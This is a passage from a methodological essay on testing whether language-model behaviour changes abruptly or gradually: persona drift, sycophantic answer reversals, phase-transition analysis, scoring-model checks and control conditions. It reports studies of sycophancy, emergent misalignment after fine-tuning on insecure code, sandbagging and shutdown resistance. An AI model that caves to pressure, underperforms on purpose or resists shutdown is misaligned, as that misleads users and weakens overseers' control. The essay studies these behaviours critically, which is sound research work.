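Kaiser and Enderby also trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations which answer the model treats as true. For questions about the model itself, the classifier's estimate stayed low in Qwen and Llama after the self-referential prompt, and rose from 0.15 to 0.27 in GPT-OSS. They see some tension with Berg and colleagues' results, and suggest it might be resolved if changing the deception features changes what the model represents as true instead of stopping it from lying.

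A yes/no score can also hide a lot of variation. In *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, Balani and Panda (2026) gave Gemini the inducing prompt from Berg and colleagues and asked it four questions about its experience. They collected 30 answers to each question, starting a new conversation for every answer. They then reduced each answer to its core claim and measured how much the claims differed in meaning (0 means no difference). The average was 0.343 for the questions about experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions such as whether free will exists, and 0.105 for questions with a checkable answer. Only the questions about experience followed the inducing prompt, so the extra variation could come from the prompt or from the subject.

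Compliance with an explicit instruction probably doesn't fully explain such reports either. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), models had access to a tool whose description implied that using it would make them feel better, and they reported feeling better. When the researchers told them to ignore such language and report only on the outcome of the task, the effect persisted in Gemini and Grok. The paper compares this to a placebo. The reports may reflect no internal state, or one that the wording has altered, so an experimenter can't take them at face value in either case.

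Berg and colleagues showed that a short prompt can reverse most models' answers to a fixed question. They do not claim to have shown that any model is conscious. They accept that a model might imitate human self-description without internally representing this as role-play, in which case the deception features would not reveal the imitation.

### Interrupting a story

The next experiment, from Ono Filho's *Interrupting the Loop* (2026), has better controls, partly because he found serious mistakes in his first version. He used base models, which have learned to continue text but have not been further trained as chatbots. He gave each model one opening sentence, such as one about a baker whose loaves never add up, and made it write 4,500 tokens without stopping. Without intervention, the models soon got stuck, and one text repeated "Highly recommended" for two thousand tokens.

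Ono Filho intervened by inserting the start of a new subject, such as "Meanwhile, in a city with no name,", at regular intervals. The model then continued as if it had written the inserted text itself. Claude Opus 5, the scoring model, rated 96-token passages that began 32 tokens after each insertion, with the preceding 600 tokens as context. It rated each passage five times, from 0 to 10, for surprise, coherence and connection (how well the passage brings distant parts of the text together), and Ono Filho used the median.

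Most conditions also included a repetition penalty. For each time a token had appeared in the last 512 positions, the software divided its probability by 1.15, so four appearances divided it by about 1.75. The table shows averages over ten opening sentences for the main target model, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

| Condition | Surprise | Connection | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.52 |
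| Repetition penalty only | 1.60 | 1.32 | 4.40 |
| Penalty and a paragraph break every 300 tokens | 1.47 | 0.97 | 4.50 |
| Penalty and "And so, as before," every 300 tokens | 1.08 | 0.89 | 3.45 |
| Penalty and a new subject every 300 tokens | 2.90 | 2.40 | 6.40 |
| The same, with the earlier text removed except for the opening sentence | 3.75 | 3.30 | 6.87 |

The paragraph break is a control that interrupts the text at the same intervals but introduces nothing new. It scored about the same as the penalty alone, while the new subject raised surprise by 1.30 points over the penalty alone (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.92). The effect therefore comes from the new subject, not the interruption itself. The effect also fades. When the insertions were 900 tokens apart, average surprise fell from 3.18 shortly after an insertion to 2.00 about 750 tokens later.

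The first version of the study, from August 2026, reported larger effects. Its passages could include the inserted words, so the scoring model counted the experimenter's sentences as the target model's. The corrected version, from October, excludes the inserted words.

Ono Filho found a second problem when he had the scoring model read whole texts. He had used four inserted sentences in rotation, and the target model had learned the cycle. When a sentence recurred, the model often repeated the text it had written after that sentence the last time. At intervals of 150 and 300 tokens, 65% to 80% of the passages were mostly copies of earlier ones. The original was often more than 600 tokens back, outside the scoring model's context, so the copy looked like a surprising return to an earlier theme. With the copied passages excluded, the gain in connection at intervals of 150 tokens fell from 2.37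 points to 0.71. The gain in surprise fell much less, from 1.42 to 1.19.

He then wrote down his predictions and repeated part of the experiment with ten new opening sentences. The new subject again produced more surprise than the penalty alone, by 1.48 points, or 0.82 without the copied passages. It also produced 0.85 points more surprise than the paragraph break, but without the copied passages the difference fell to 0.52 and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.20).

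The gains are also only local. When the scoring model rated whole texts, no condition averaged more than 2.5 on any scale. Texts with a new subject every 150 tokens scored 0.10 for surprise, compared with 1.40 for the penalty alone, because they read like a series of restarts.

### Three checks on the scoring model

Ono Filho checked his scoring model in three ways, first by repeating the ratings. Claude Opus 5 rated 89 passages five times each, and the typical spread of its scores was 0.71 points. The spread for a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, was only 0.27, but mainly because it gave almost every passage a 0 for connection, so a low spread doesn't show that a model's scores are informative.

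Two of the conditions happened to produce identical texts, which Opus 5 rated separately. This allowed a better test of repeatability. The two median scores matched exactly in 91% of 79 passages for surprise, 85% for connection and 71% for coherence.

For the second check, Ono Filho had a model from another company, Kimi K2.6, rate 160 passages chosen under the corrected procedure. He compared its rankings with those of Opus 5 using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two raters put the passages in the same order and 0 when their orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.75 for surprise, 0.80 for connection and 0.65 for coherence. An earlier sample of 140 passages gave similar values. Kimi's scores there were about a point higher on average, but it ranked the conditions in much the same order. This agreement makes it unlikely that the results are specific to one company's models, although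 the two models could still share a bias.

In the third check, three human readers rated 63 passages for surprise and coherence without knowing which condition each came from. Their average ratings correlated moderately with Opus 5's scores, at 0.58 for surprise and 0.52 for coherence. The readers did not agree closely with one another either, and the correlations between their surprise ratings ranged from 0.25 to 0.71. Their average surprise rating was 6.5 for texts with a new subject every 300 tokens, 3.6 for those with only the repetition penalty and 1.5 for those without any intervention.

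The readers rated the texts with only the repetition penalty the most coherent, at 7.7, and the interrupted texts between 5.7 and 6.3. The scoring model, Opus 5, instead gave higher coherence scores to the interrupted texts.

The human ratings are also seriously limited. The passages came from the first version of the study and could contain the inserted words, so the experimenter's own sentences may have caused some of the surprise readers felt. Readers did not rate connection, the score that copying distorted most. Ono Filho prepared a second round with corrected passages but did not run it.

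### The turn at which an answer changes

In the experiments described so far, the experimenter chooses when to intervene and then looks for a difference, but studies of long conversations have to find out when the change happens. Some of these studies start with a correct answer and have a simulated or scripted user repeatedly object to it. Researchers call it sycophancy when the model gives in without new evidence.

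*Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) defines the moment of change as the first incorrect answer in such a conversation. It applies survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use to study how long patients live after a diagnosis. A common calculation in survival analysis gives the share of conversations that are still free of errors after turn t:

S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ)

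Here n is the number of conversations without an error before a given turn, and d is the number in which the first error occurs at that turn. Suppose that, of ten conversations, two have their first error at turn 3 and four more at turn 4. The share without an error is 0.8 after turn 3 and 0.8 × (1 − 4/8) = 0.4 after turn 4. The risk of an error rises from 2 in 10 at turn 3 to 4 in 8 at turn 4, which an average error rate for the whole conversation would not show. The method can also use conversations that end before any error, because they count until they end.

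*SPINE* (2026) counts a later wrong answer as a collapse only if the model's first response was correct, since a model that starts out wrong has no correct position to abandon. It measures collapse every five turns, so it can't place the change more precisely than that. It also finds that some models give way briefly and then return to the correct answer, and that models that resist pressure better are more likely to recover. Counting only the first error would not distinguish a model that recovers at the next turn from one that never does.

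The moment of change can also depend on which part of a response the experimenter scores. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) studied reasoning models over eight turns of pressure. In models that reason well, the most common failure was for the final answer to become wrong while the written reasoning stayed correct throughout. In such cases, scoring only the final answers would show a complete reversal, while scoring only the reasoning would show no change.

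### Measuring drift away from a persona

Persona drift has no correct answer to check against, so researchers compare a model with its own earlier behaviour. *SPASM* (2026) does this for models that play an assigned character. Before the conversation begins, the model answers questions about the character's concerns, emotions and motivation. It answers the same questions again at later points, and the software converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The drift at turn t is the distance between the new answer and the original one:

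Driftₜ = d(emb(rₜ), emb(r₀))

In this formula, r₀ is the answer from before the conversation, rₜ is the answer at turn t, and d is the cosine distance, which is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. *SPASM* then summarises each conversation by the area under the drift curve. The area measures total drift but not when it happened. Drift of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 over four turns gives the same area as 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

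*ContextEcho* measures drift in the ordinary assistant persona by putting test questions to models at 12 points in a coding session of 9,643 steps. It covers 23 models from ten organisations. Neither the company behind a model nor the amount of reasoning the model does was enough to predict how far it would drift. Replacing the earlier conversation with a shorter version did not reliably reset the drift, but inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens just before the question largely did. The drift therefore seems to depend heavily on the text the model has just read.

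Other measurements come from conversations without test questions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* cites a 2024 experiment in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. *The Assistant Axis* tracked activations and averaged them at each turn over all the conversations that reached that turn. The resulting curve shows how far a model typically moves on a given subject, but not the turn at which any particular conversation changed.

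### What the better designs share

The more convincing of these experiments separate the measurement from whatever is supposed to cause the change. Berg and colleagues ask the same final question after every prompt, and *SPASM* repeats its questions word for word. Most also test how the target model behaves before the intervention or without it. *SPINE* does this by checking the first answer, and the question-only condition that exposed the problem with Claude 4 Opus does it too.

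A good control also contains as much of the intervention as possible. Ono Filho's control uses paragraph breaks, which interrupt the text without changing the subject. Berg and colleagues have no comparable control for the ban on third-person explanation, so compliance could still plausibly explain their results.

It also helps to have evidence that could contradict the scoring model, such as correct answers, activations or human readers' judgements. Ono Filho found his most damaging error by reading the texts as whole documents, after repeated ratings had shown that his scoring model was consistent.

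## How can an abrupt change be told from a gradual one or a plain difference?

In physics, a phase transition is an abrupt change in the overall behaviour of a large system of interacting parts, such as water boiling. As water heats up at normal pressure, its density falls only slightly until the temperature reaches 100 °C. The water then turns to steam, and its density drops more than a thousandfold.

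In this example, temperature is the control parameter, the quantity the experimenter varies. Density is the order parameter, a single number that distinguishes the phases. The critical value is the temperature at which the density jumps.

Comparing a language model's responses to two prompts can show a difference, but not whether the change between them is abrupt or gradual. Similarly, measuring the density of only cold water and steam would not show whether density changes all at once or a little with every degree. Before calling a change in a model a phase transition, an experimenter needs to vary something in small steps, measure an order parameter in the same way at each step, and show that most of the change falls within a narrow part of the range. Sato's tone scores could perhaps serve as order parameters, but his prompts did not differ by degrees. He could only have found a jump within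 a response, and his Phase Shift Point was inconsistent there.

Even a clear jump may not be a phase transition in the physicist's sense. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) use the term more loosely, for any sudden shift in a system's qualitative behaviour as a control parameter varies. When they raised the temperature setting of Pythia 70M, a small open model, its output went from sensible to random at around 0.5. But they saw a similar change in a much simpler model that draws words by their overall frequency. Because the words in that model don't influence one another, they suggest that "crossover" may be a better term for the change in Pythia.

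### A graded series of prompts

The most direct test is to try intermediate prompts between the two. In the fern experiment, the experimenter could put eight sentences of background before the question and vary how many mention the late grandmother, from none to all eight. The rest would mention the garden centre, so the prompt would stay about the same length. The table shows three invented patterns of average warmth.

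| Sentences about the grandmother | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| S-shaped curve | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
| Straight line | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

To tell the three patterns apart, the experimenter can fit a logistic curve to the scores:

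score = a + (b − a) / (1 + e^(−(k − m)/w))

Here k is the number of sentences about the grandmother, a and b are the lower and upper levels, m is the midpoint of the change and w is its width. The S-shaped curve in the table has m = 4 and w = 1. As w approaches zero the curve becomes a step, and when w is large the curve is almost straight over the range tested. Calling the change abrupt therefore means claiming that w is small, and the experimenter can estimate w with a confidence interval.

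A series of prompts can't show whether the change between two neighbouring prompts is gradual. A jump between four and five sentences might turn out to be gradual if the experimenter added the fifth sentence word by word. Telling a step from a straight line also requires enough responses to each prompt. If the scores for one prompt have a standard deviation of 1.2, the average of five responses has a standard error of about 0.54. At four sentences, the step and the straight line are 1.3 points apart, so five responses per prompt might be just enough to separate them. Telling a step from a steep curve would take many more responses.

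Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, ran a graded series in which the control parameter was the number of examples in the prompt. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether various statements were something it would say. Before each question, they placed up to 128 similar questions with the answers that a particular persona, such as a psychopathic or narcissistic one, would give. Their order parameter was the probability that the model's next answer would fit the persona, which they read directly from its token probabilities. The probability rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. It typically rose fastest near 0.5.

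They describe such shifts as sudden, but their explanation involves only a steady accumulation of evidence. It uses log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of the persona:

log odds after the examples = log odds before the examples + evidence from the examples

If the log odds start at −4 and rise by 1 at each step, the probability goes from 0.02 to 0.05, 0.12, 0.27, 0.50, 0.73, 0.88, 0.95 and 0.98. The evidence grows at a constant rate, but the probability rises by only 0.03 at the first step and by 0.23 at each of the two middle steps. In the fitted version, each further example adds a little less evidence than the last. Its predictions for held-out data had an average correlation of 0.98 with the measured probabilities.

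An S-shaped curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has switched from one internal state to another. The curve may still matter in practice, because a few extra examples near the midpoint can change most of the answers.

### Comparing whole distributions of text

With a graded series of prompts, the experimenter must still decide what to score. Arnold and colleagues avoid this with a four-step method that compares everything the model might write.

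1. Choose a control parameter T and a series of evenly spaced values for it.
2. Generate many outputs at each value and calculate their probabilities.
3. At each point midway between two neighbouring values, average the probabilities over the L nearest values on the left, which gives a distribution p. Do the same on the right, which gives a distribution q.
4. Calculate how different p and q are. A peak in this dissimilarity marks a possible critical value.

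They tried several measures and mostly used one they call linear dissimilarity. It reflects how well an ideal classifier could tell from a single output which side the output came from. One can write it as

D = ½ Σ (p(x) − q(x))² / (p(x) + q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible outputs x. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no output in common.

Their simplest example is the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?", in which T is a whole number. Suppose, with invented probabilities, that a model answers "True" with probability 0.05 for every number up to 42 and 0.95 for every number from 43, and otherwise answers "False". With L = 3, the comparison at 42.5 gives

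D = ½ (0.9²/1 + 0.9²/1) = 0.81

At 44.5, the left group is 42, 43 and 44, so its average probability of "True" is 0.65. The right group still has 0.95, and D is 0.14. At 45.5, both groups have 0.95 and D is 0. If the probability of "True" instead climbed from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, D would never exceed 0.04 and would have no sharp peak.

For the real test, the researchers generated 10,280 outputs of ten tokens for each number. Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat-trained version of Llama 3 both had a clear peak around 42, but the base models, which had not received this further training, did not.

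When the whole prompt was just the bare number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. This is probably because their tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 upwards as two. The change in the output was real and abrupt, but it probably had nothing to do with what the numbers mean. In an experiment on tone, changing a single word of the prompt could cross a similar boundary.

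The method compares the target model's own token probabilities, so it needs no scoring model. The experimenter multiplies the probabilities of a text's successive tokens to get the probability of the whole text, and can do this for the same text at every value of T. Because no one has to rate the text for warmth, a poor scale or an inconsistent scoring model can't distort the result. The method may also detect changes that nobody thought to score.

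However, a peak doesn't show what changed. It could come from a warmer tone, a different answer or just a new opening word, and the experimenter would have to read or score the outputs to find out. The method also requires access to the probabilities, which users of Monday in ChatGPT did not have. Arnold and colleagues suggest that a classifier trained to tell the two sides apart could give an approximate measure when only the texts are available.

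A peak may not mark a lasting change. When the researchers compared Pythia at successive stages of its training, they found sharp peaks at three points where the output changed drastically and then returned almost to normal at the next stage. They do not count these as transitions between two phases. Increasing L, the number of values averaged on each side of a point, makes such outliers less prominent. A test of the "rapid and sustained" change that Sato described would have to check both that the change is rapid and that it lasts.

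### Finding the change point within a response

An experimenter can look for a jump within a response by dividing the text into segments and having the scoring model rate each one. Change-point detection then looks for the best place to split the series of ratings. In its simplest form, it tries every possible split, adds up the squared differences between each rating and its side's average, and chooses the split with the smallest total.

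The table compares the invented reply about the grandmother's fern with one whose warmth rises steadily.

| Ratings of the six sentences | Error with one constant level | Error with the best split | Error with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2, 7, 7 | 33.3 | 0 | 10.5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 17.5 | 4.0 | 0 |

For the steady rise, splitting the series after the third sentence reduces the error from 17.5 to 4.0, but a straight line fits better still. An experimenter who compared only the first two columns would wrongly conclude that this reply also had a change point. Real ratings are noisy, and a split has more adjustable numbers than a line, so the comparison must also allow for the split fitting better by chance.

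Reading the segments in order may also bias the scoring model toward rating later ones as warmer. Rating them separately and in random order would prevent this, although some sentences are hard to judge without context. Sato had the scoring model identify the point of change while reading the whole response, which gives no way to tell a jump from a steady rise.

Ratings of one finished text also can't show when its ending became likely. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) investigated this with GPT-3.5 in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*. They went through one response token by token. At each position, they considered up to ten tokens that the model had at least a 5% probability of choosing, and generated 30 continuations from each. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from every continuation. They then weighted the answers by their probabilities to estimate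 how likely the model was, at each position, to end with each answer.

They then measured how far this distribution had moved from its starting point and applied a change-point model to the result. The model can fit a separate level and slope to each segment, so a steady drift does not require a change point. They accepted a change only if the data favoured at least one change point over none by a factor of more than nine.

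In one question, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. Until the 34th token, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. At that token the model named Mia Sara instead, and the distribution of final answers collapsed to that wrong answer. Other forks were less obvious. In one arithmetic problem, the most likely answer depended on whether the model wrote an opening bracket or the word "by".

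The researchers analysed 30 questions for each of seven tasks. They found at least one change point in 63% of responses to a task of joining the last letters of names, 43% for a test of general knowledge and 0% for a simple puzzle about coin flips. For short stories, the only creative task, the figure was 7%. The model had to end each story with one of two given sentences, so even this task provides little evidence about free writing. The method also takes a lot of computation, about a million tokens per response.

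The same procedure could test a change of tone if the experimenter scored how warmly each continuation ended instead of extracting an answer. If nearly all continuations from Monday's usual opening jibe ended warmly, a warm ending would have been likely from the start, even though the visible tone changed later. If the share of warm endings jumped at one sentence, that sentence would be a much better candidate for a transition.

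### How a scale can create a jump

Scores can make a gradual change look sudden. In the invented example below, the average warmth of the responses rises by half a point at each step. The second row shows the scores from a scoring model that gives a 3 to anything below 5 and a 7 to anything else. The last two rows show the share of responses with a warmth above 5, assuming that individual responses are normally distributed around the average.

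| Average warmth | 3.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banded rating of an average response | 3 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Share above 5, standard deviation 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 98% | 100% |
| Share above 5, standard deviation 2 | 23% | 31% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 69% | 77% |

The banded rating turns the steady rise into a single jump. A threshold has much the same effect when the responses are similar, but not when they vary widely. How abrupt the change looks therefore depends on how much the responses vary as well as on how fast their average changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) expresses a thresholded score as A = P(Z > τ), the probability that a continuous score Z exceeds a threshold τ, and recommends using a continuous score instead where possible.

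Sato's Tone Phase scale was much finer than a two-band scale. But a scoring model that overuses certain numbers, as Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done with its ten identical scores of 8, could reduce even an eleven-point scale to a few broad bands.

This objection became well known through a debate about emergent abilities, skills that seem to be absent from small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness usually comes from the measure. Suppose a correct answer consists of five tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p. The whole answer is then right with probability p⁵. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, the share of correct answers goes from 0.03 to 0.08, 0.17, 0.33 and 0.59, so steady improvement on each token looks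 like a sudden jump in accuracy.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested GPT-3 models of different sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on the longer answers rose sharply with model size, but when the same outputs were scored by the number of tokens that needed correcting, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test questions also showed that the small models, which had seemed unable to do the tasks, were doing better than chance.

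They then examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that another researcher had identified there appeared under two measures that give either full marks or none. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared under the Brier score. For a question with two possible answers, this score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.

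Later work found that some jumps remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) plots performance on two multiple-choice tests against pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rather than model size. Performance was better than random guessing only once the loss fell below a certain value, whether measured by accuracy, the Brier score or the probability of the correct answer. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise concludes that continuous measures smooth out some jumps but not all.

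An experimenter who finds a jump in tone should at least check whether it still appears on a finer scale. If it does, the original scale's bands or threshold probably did not create it. If it disappears, the evidence supports a difference between the prompts but not an abrupt shift.

### How an average can hide one

Averaging can have the opposite effect. Suppose the tone of five responses jumps from 2 to 7, each time at a different sentence.

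| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Response B | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Response C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Response D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Response E | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Average | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

The average rating rises steadily even though each of the five responses changes abruptly. The individual ratings show the difference. At the fourth sentence, three responses score 7 and two score 2, for an average of 5. If each response had warmed up gradually at the same rate, all five would score about 5 there.

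Lining the responses up at their largest jumps before averaging them would produce an apparent transition even from pure noise, because random ratings also have a largest jump. A safer way is to rate each response twice, locate the jump with the first set of ratings and measure its size with the second.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small language models to add numbers, changing only the random starting conditions between models of the same size. As size increased, average accuracy rose fairly smoothly, but the most common accuracy jumped. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to add numbers longer than those in training and one that had not.

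The researchers saw something similar when they reset part of Qwen2.5-0.5B at random and trained it again, 80 times for each mixture of training data. When 10% of the data came from the multiple-choice test MMLU, some of the resulting models scored close to 0% because they had not learned the answer format. Others scored at least 25%, the level of random guessing. The two groups were still visible when they used a continuous measure of error, so a threshold in the scoring can't fully explain the split.

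Zhao and colleagues conclude that individual training runs can jump while the probability of success changes gradually. The same may be true of prompts. With four sentences about the grandmother, half of the responses might be dry and half tender, and with five, slightly more might be tender. The two kinds of response would differ sharply, but there would be no critical number of sentences at which one replaced the other. An average score of 3.7 at the midpoint could come from this mixture or from ten lukewarm responses, so the experimenter needs to publish the individual scores.

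### Emergent misalignment as a test case

The number of training steps is another control parameter. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised set of data, sometimes has a side effect called emergent misalignment. For instance, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Arnold and Lörch examined this in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Several other studies score answers from checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during fine-tuning, and these scores can serve as order parameters.

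Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned one version of each model on insecure code and, as a control, another on secure code. They gave each version 240 unfinished sentences and collected three completions of each. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how well the completions agreed with human values, from 0 to 10, and the order parameter was the difference in ratings between the two versions. In one run with DeepSeek-V3.1, the difference stayed near zero until step 8 of 40, then grew sharply. By step 8 the model had already learned 93% of the insecure-coding task, so most of the change in its coding came before the sharp change in its ratings.

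Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect consistently, and the point of change also varied between runs. In the seven runs where the effect occurred, the last checkpoint without a significant difference ranged from step 8 to step 36. For Qwen3-235B, it was step 24 in one run and step 12 in another. These figures depend on sample size, because more completions might reveal a small difference earlier. About eight checkpoints per run are too few to distinguish a true jump from a steep but continuous change.

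Different scores may give different critical values even within one run. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the score for insecure code rose above its baseline slightly before the scores for broader misbehaviour did. Further training on secure code then reversed the effect, in 35 steps by the main misalignment score but much more slowly by some of the others.

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeatedly switched a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model between harmful and sound financial advice. GPT-4o mini rated the model's answers to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Under this rule, a drop in alignment from 35 to 25 would change a coherent answer's label to misaligned, but a larger drop from 60 to 35 would not.

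A difference in answer length produced much of what looked like a sudden and lasting change in the model's values. About 40 examples of sound advice seemed enough to realign the model, and it stayed aligned when the researchers went back to training it on harmful advice. But the sound answers in the training data were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid realignment largely disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

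Rao and colleagues also looked for a matching jump inside the model. Turner and colleagues had earlier reported a sharp turn in the direction of the weights that fine-tuning adjusts, at about the time misalignment appeared. Rao and colleagues found one such spike around step 200 of the first phase, but it did not match the misalignment scores, and later phases had many peaks and troughs whether the model was getting better or worse. For this model, the evidence of an abrupt shift comes only from the thresholded ratings.

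## What must the control conditions rule out?

An experimenter has to find out what caused a change, whether it was abrupt or gradual. Two prompts usually differ in several ways, and any of those differences could have caused the change.

Experimenters can easily miss such a difference. Early in the twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by stamping his hoof, but he was responding to cues that his trainer unknowingly gave through his breathing. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, retell the story as a warning to people who study deceptive behaviour in AI. One of their examples is a study of sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on a test. The experimenters told a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, and in the control condition they told it to answer correctly. The model gave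 more wrong answers in the first condition. Summerfield and colleagues object that this doesn't rule out the more mundane explanation that models tend to follow instructions.

Some studies give a model two conflicting instructions, to complete a task and to shut itself down, and treat any wavering as resistance to shutdown. An experimenter could test this interpretation by setting up the same conflict with harmless content, such as which of two desserts to recommend. If the model wavers just as often over desserts, its behaviour has little to do with shutdown.

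### Six rival explanations

The table shows how this reasoning applies to the fern experiment, where a prompt about a late grandmother's plant may get a warmer answer than one about a plant from the garden centre.

| Rival explanation | How it could produce a warmer answer | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Length | A longer prompt or answer leaves more room for kind remarks | Match the prompts in length and compare answers of similar length |
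| Topic | Any mention of family leads to talk about family | "My grandmother runs the garden centre where I bought this fern" |
| Echoed tone | Affectionate wording in the prompt comes back in the answer | "I adore this ridiculous fern from the garden centre" |
| Different task | The prompt asks for comfort as well as advice | End both prompts with the same question |
| Persona | The chatbot's instructions make it warm towards everyone | Repeat both prompts without the persona |
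| One wording | A single word, such as "late", sets the tone | Write several versions of each prompt |

Sato matched the length of his prompts, but prompts of equal length can still get answers of very different lengths. *AlienBench* (Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen, 2026) had this problem when it asked language models to describe alien creatures. Three scoring models counted how many of ten biological features, such as body symmetry or means of movement, differed in kind from those of Earth animals. Longer descriptions mention more features and so tend to score higher. Ministral 3 14B had the highest average of the ten models tested, but Grok 4.7 and Llama 4 Maverick came first when the researchers divided the scores by text length.

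If the inducing prompt contains extra text, the control should contain extra text of the same kind. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) tested whether a short explanation of a grammatical rule helps a model choose the more acceptable of two sentences. In the control condition, the model received an explanation of a rule unrelated to the sentences. A gain over this control must come from the content of the explanation, because the model receives a grammatical explanation in both conditions.

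A control can also contain some of the feature it is supposed to leave out. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) investigated why small models often repeat a command they have just seen fail. One rival explanation was that any recorded failure makes any plausible command more likely. The researchers therefore tried a placebo transcript in which a different command had failed. This removed most of the effect, so the effect depends mainly on the exact command. But the placebo command shared most of its tokens with the original, so the model could still copy those shared tokens. The comparison therefore gives only a minimum estimate of how much copying matters.

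### Tone, task and persona in the Monday study

Sato's tone prompts all have the same two subjects and almost the same length, so the control conditions still have to rule out the task, the echoed tone, the persona and the wording as explanations for a behavioural shift.

The most obvious problem is that the tasks differ, since the emotional fused prompt asks about feelings and the control does not. In the ratings Sato prints, GPT-4o counted content that answered the prompt as emotional tone. For example, it quoted "That discomfort? That's emotion." from the response to the fused prompt and labelled it the pivot point, but the quoted text answers the user's question about how a pattern could affect people.

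The task can't explain everything, though, because the emotional separate prompt scored almost as high as the fused one, even though the user asks only for an account of each subject. Its wording is the more emotional of the two, since the user calls tilings "mesmerizing" and speaks of their "quiet mathematical poetry". Monday may have picked up this tone. The user also mentions their mother, and GPT-4o listed "your mom" among the emotive markers in the response. The control prompt mentions no relatives, so a similar remark from Monday was less likely.

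Monday had the same personality in every condition, so the persona alone can't explain a difference between prompts, but it can raise all the scores. The control responses averaged 6.09 on the Tsun-Dere scale, which left less than four points for any increase. In the printed examples, Monday opens its responses to both the control and the fused prompt with a version of "look at you", and GPT-4o counted this as a sign of admiration both times. All three printed responses end with a teasing question.

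The scoring prompt told GPT-4o to compare the warmth of each response with Monday's "default system tone". It didn't include an example of that tone, so GPT-4o had to guess what was normal for Monday.

A persona can also react more strongly to some subjects than to others. A sarcastic persona might tease a plan to move people with mathematics more than a question about materials. The difference between the prompts would then be real, but it might disappear with an ordinary assistant.

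### Three wordings of the control

Sato wrote a control prompt and two alternatives. One alternative, which he labelled as mixed in tone, asks what to consider when putting tilings into handcrafted objects. The other, which he labelled "Dry Logical", asks about mechanical and procedural constraints. The first version of the study reports scores for all three prompts, but the revised version reports scores for only one.

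The table shows GPT-4o's average Tsun-Dere scores in the first version. The p-values come from applying Sato's one-tailed Welch t-test to his individual scores.

| Prompt | Average score | p-value against the emotional fused prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional, fused | 7.24 | – |
| Control used in the revised version | 6.66 | 0.028 |
| Second control wording | 6.96 | about 0.17 |
| Third control wording | 6.98 | about 0.17 |

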